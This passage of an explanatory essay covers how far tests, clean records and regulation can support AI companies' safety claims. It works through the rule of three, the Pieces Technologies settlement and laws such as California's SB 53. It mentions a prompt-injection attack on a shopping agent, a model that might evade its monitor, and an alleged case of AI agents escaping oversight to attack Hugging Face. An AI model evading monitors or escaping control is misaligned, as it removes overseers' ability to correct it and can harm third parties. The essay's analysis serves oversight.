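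The starting figure matters as well. In the table below, 22 percent corresponds to the 2018 conference, where 78 percent of the defences failed.

| Chance that the defence holds, before the test | After it passes a static test | After it passes an adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 51% |
| 22% | 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |

People who disagree about the prior will still disagree after either test, but passing a good adaptive test should raise everyone's estimate much more than passing the other. Someone who began at 10 percent would then be at 51 percent, and would still have reason to want another adaptive test. If a second team attacks the defence in a different way and also fails, that estimate rises to about 91 percent, but repeating the first team's attacks would add almost nothing.

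Selective publication can make a passed test much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer commissions ten separate adaptive tests and publishes only a success. A broken defence that passes each test 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing at least one. The published pass then justifies only about 15 percent confidence in the defence, instead of 51 percent. A customer therefore needs to know how many tests the developer commissioned as well as the published result.

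### The rule of three

Many safety claims rest on a run of trials without a failure. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered a rule for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Under this rule, a surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths may still have a true death rate of up to 3 percent. The approximation works for more than about 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side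 effect that never appeared in their trials.

The result is an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. A drug that has harmed nobody in 300 patients may well have a true risk far below 1 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating this limit as the actual rate can lead to bad decisions later, and advises analysts to include whatever else they know about the risk. A clean record is also evidence of safety only if someone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

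Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were feeding patients' data to the product in real time, according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General. The state's investigators concluded the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate", and Pieces settled in September 2024.

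By the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time doctor. If the doctor noticed only half of the severe errors, the number of summaries to check would double to 600,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces' product had written more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough for either test, but only summaries that someone has checked count toward the total.

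The risk implied by an error rate depends on its unit. If "one per 100,000" meant one severe error per 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, up to one summary in 5,000 could contain one. A hospital that read the figure as a rate per patient could have underestimated the risk by a factor of up to 20.

Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its error rate accurately, and paid no penalty. It also said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement therefore does not prove the claim was false, and the state's announcement gave no error rate of its own. But severe errors this rare are hard to count, so a hospital had good reason to ask for the data before believing the figure.

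### How little a clean record can prove

For computer programs that run continuously, reliability is judged by hours of operation instead of separate trials. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who had no opinion about a program's reliability before watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only one half.

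Civil aviation limits some systems to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that such requirements prompted their original paper. For even odds that a program will run another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. Running many copies at once would accumulate the hours faster, but only once they are in use. The observer could also start with a strong belief in the program, but to expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, they would need to have expected nearly that many before the test.

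A developer's good record on earlier projects is limited evidence that a new fix will hold. If the developer's last n fixes all held, and we knew nothing about its work beforehand, the estimated chance that the next one will hold is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, the estimate is 6/7, so the next fix still has about a 14 percent chance of failing. This assumes the new fix resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

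Each fix weakens the evidence gathered before it. A bad repair can add a fault of any size, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from a new period of running without trouble. A chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months may never build up a long trouble-free record.

None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers could learn this only from long use of many copies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

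The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, but an attacker picks the inputs most likely to cause a failure. A chatbot that has answered 300,000 ordinary questions safely may fail on the first question from someone who has studied its weaknesses.

### Five questions for a reader

Few readers will do these sums, but most can find out whether an announcement contains the facts that the sums would need.

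| Question | Answers that support the claim | Answers that add little |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the company claim? | A named fault, the products covered and a rate with its unit | "Safer than ever" |
| Who tested the fix? | Outsiders who could publish a bad result | The team that built it |
| Could the testers adapt? | They knew how the fix worked and changed their attacks | They used a fixed list of old attacks |
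| How long has the fix been in use? | A year or more, with people looking for failures | A few days, or longer with nobody looking |
| What would count as failure? | A result that the company named in advance | Nothing stated |

A company might announce, "We have fixed the flaw that let web pages take over our shopping agent. None of 2,000 known attacks succeeded." "The flaw" could mean one route of attack or every route. The company tested the fix itself, using a fixed list of attacks, and the fix is a day old. By the rule of three, attacks like those on the list would succeed less than 0.15 percent of the time, but the test provides no such limit for new attacks. A reader who was 22 percent confident in the claim before seeing this evidence should now be about 25 percent confident.

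Six months later, an outside team that knows how the fix works spends two weeks rewriting the attacks, and none succeeds. The company had said in advance that any purchase ordered by a web page would count as a failure. With the pass rates used above, the reader's belief in the claim rises to about 76 percent. People need more confidence when a failure would do more harm, so 76 percent may be enough to let the agent order groceries, but probably not to give it access to a savings account.

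If an announcement leaves most of these questions unanswered, the reader's estimate should stay close to the base rate. Missing details are only weak evidence that a fix is bad, because press offices also leave out facts that would help their case. A very precise number given without a method, such as AECL's "five orders of magnitude" for the Therac-25, deserves particular suspicion.

### Laws on claims, incidents and corrections

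Customers cannot demand the underlying evidence, but some regulators can. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser that says tests prove something must already have those tests. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on the cost of checking it. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general text. However, the FTC usually acts only after customers have seen a claim, and its rule fits an advertisement better than a chief executive's remarks about research.

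States have similar laws, and Texas used its own against Pieces. For five years, the settlement requires the company either to explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known limits and foreseeable misuse of its products. These terms would provide answers to the first two of the five questions for any number Pieces advertises.

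Other states are suing over broader assurances. In June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California sued the company in November over the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Neither state has proved its allegations, but if California does, its case would show that a court can hold an AI company to a general statement about its internal safeguards.

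The European Union's AI Act focuses on what companies do after something goes wrong. If the maker of a *high-risk* system, such as software that screens job applicants, finds that the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The maker must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases, and then investigate. The EU set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties but has moved to postpone many of them to December 2027. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them against attacks and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The Act also requires makers to keep monitoring high-risk systems in use, but it does not require an independent retest of each announced fix.

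California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating AI developers' safety claims directly. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report certain critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A false statement doesn't break this rule if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

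The word "catastrophic" excludes most of the claims examined here because it covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about Grok's altered photographs would fall outside it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote this law and a broader bill that the governor vetoed, considers that a mistake. California brought its November suit under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

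A framework that a company writes for itself can also be hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can settle such a dispute only if the framework is specific enough for someone to show that the company did not follow it.

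*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic approach of California's law. Companies know most about their own systems, so the state lets them design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The report also concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

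Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could in principle test whether a fix worked before the company announced it.

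### Safety cases, limits on claims and independent retests

A regulator can also ask for a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence has used a version of this for software. The contractor has to show that the delivered system meets its reliability goals, instead of following a fixed list of procedures. A good safety case would state the claim, its conditions and the evidence for each step, so a reviewer could find the weakest step.

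A safety argument depends on its assumptions, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest being cautious and treating the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. Suppose a company calculates that its monitor will miss one dangerous action in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model can recognise and evade the monitor. The cautious estimate of the chance of a miss is then about 1 percent, and the one in a million adds almost nothing to it. The same reasoning would have exposed the weakness in AECL's 1983 analysis, which assumed that there were no programming errors.

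Regulators can also limit how reliable companies may assume a safeguard is. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety system. An AI regulator could set a similar limit for any safeguard that depends on a model resisting attack, which would push companies to add controls outside the model.

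The most direct check is a retest by someone the company did not choose. American road safety officials can already do this through a recall query. For AI, a regulator could keep a public register of major safety fixes, listing the exact claim for each and the result that would refute it. Independent testers could examine a sample of the fixes soon after release and again a year later. If the sample were random, the results would also show how often AI companies' safety claims fail, which is not yet known.

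### Cost, delay, secrecy and silence

Such checks would be expensive, and a small company may struggle to pay the skilled people that adaptive testing needs. But the cost depends on the claim. A company that advertises less than one severe error per 1,000 answers needs about 3,000 trials without such an error, while a claim of less than one per 100,000 would need about 300,000. A company that cannot afford to test a strong claim can publish a weaker one. Regulators could also save the most expensive tests for fixes whose failure would do the most harm.

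Waiting for a retest could leave people exposed to a known danger. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a partial patch today may protect more people than a complete one next month. This is a strong reason not to make every fix wait for approval, but a weaker reason to let a company say the problem is fixed before someone else has checked. The company could release the patch at once and describe it as temporary until then.

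Companies also have reasons to keep the details secret, because a full description of a defence may help attackers and may reveal trade secrets. A regulator could give the details to testers in confidence and publish only the method and the result. The public would then have to trust the testers, whose mistakes would be harder to find. Outsiders already have this problem with Waymo's school bus incidents, because the count is confidential.

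The most serious objection to punishing failed claims is that companies could say less. If a company were fined $10 million whenever an announced fix failed, and 7 percent of its fixes failed, each announcement would carry an expected cost of $700,000, even if the company did careful work and described it honestly. Its lawyers would probably recommend fixing problems without announcing them, or saying only "we have taken steps". Customers would then not learn that they had been at risk, and researchers would have fewer claims to test.

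Regulators can reduce this danger by punishing only claims that lacked evidence when the company made them, rather than every claim that later proves wrong. The FTC's rule works this way, and California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith has a similar effect. American aviation goes further for individuals, since pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

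Under a rule that covers only false statements, a company could still avoid risk by staying vague or silent, even if regulators were lenient towards honest mistakes. Regulators would also have to require companies to announce serious faults, as carmakers already must for safety defects.
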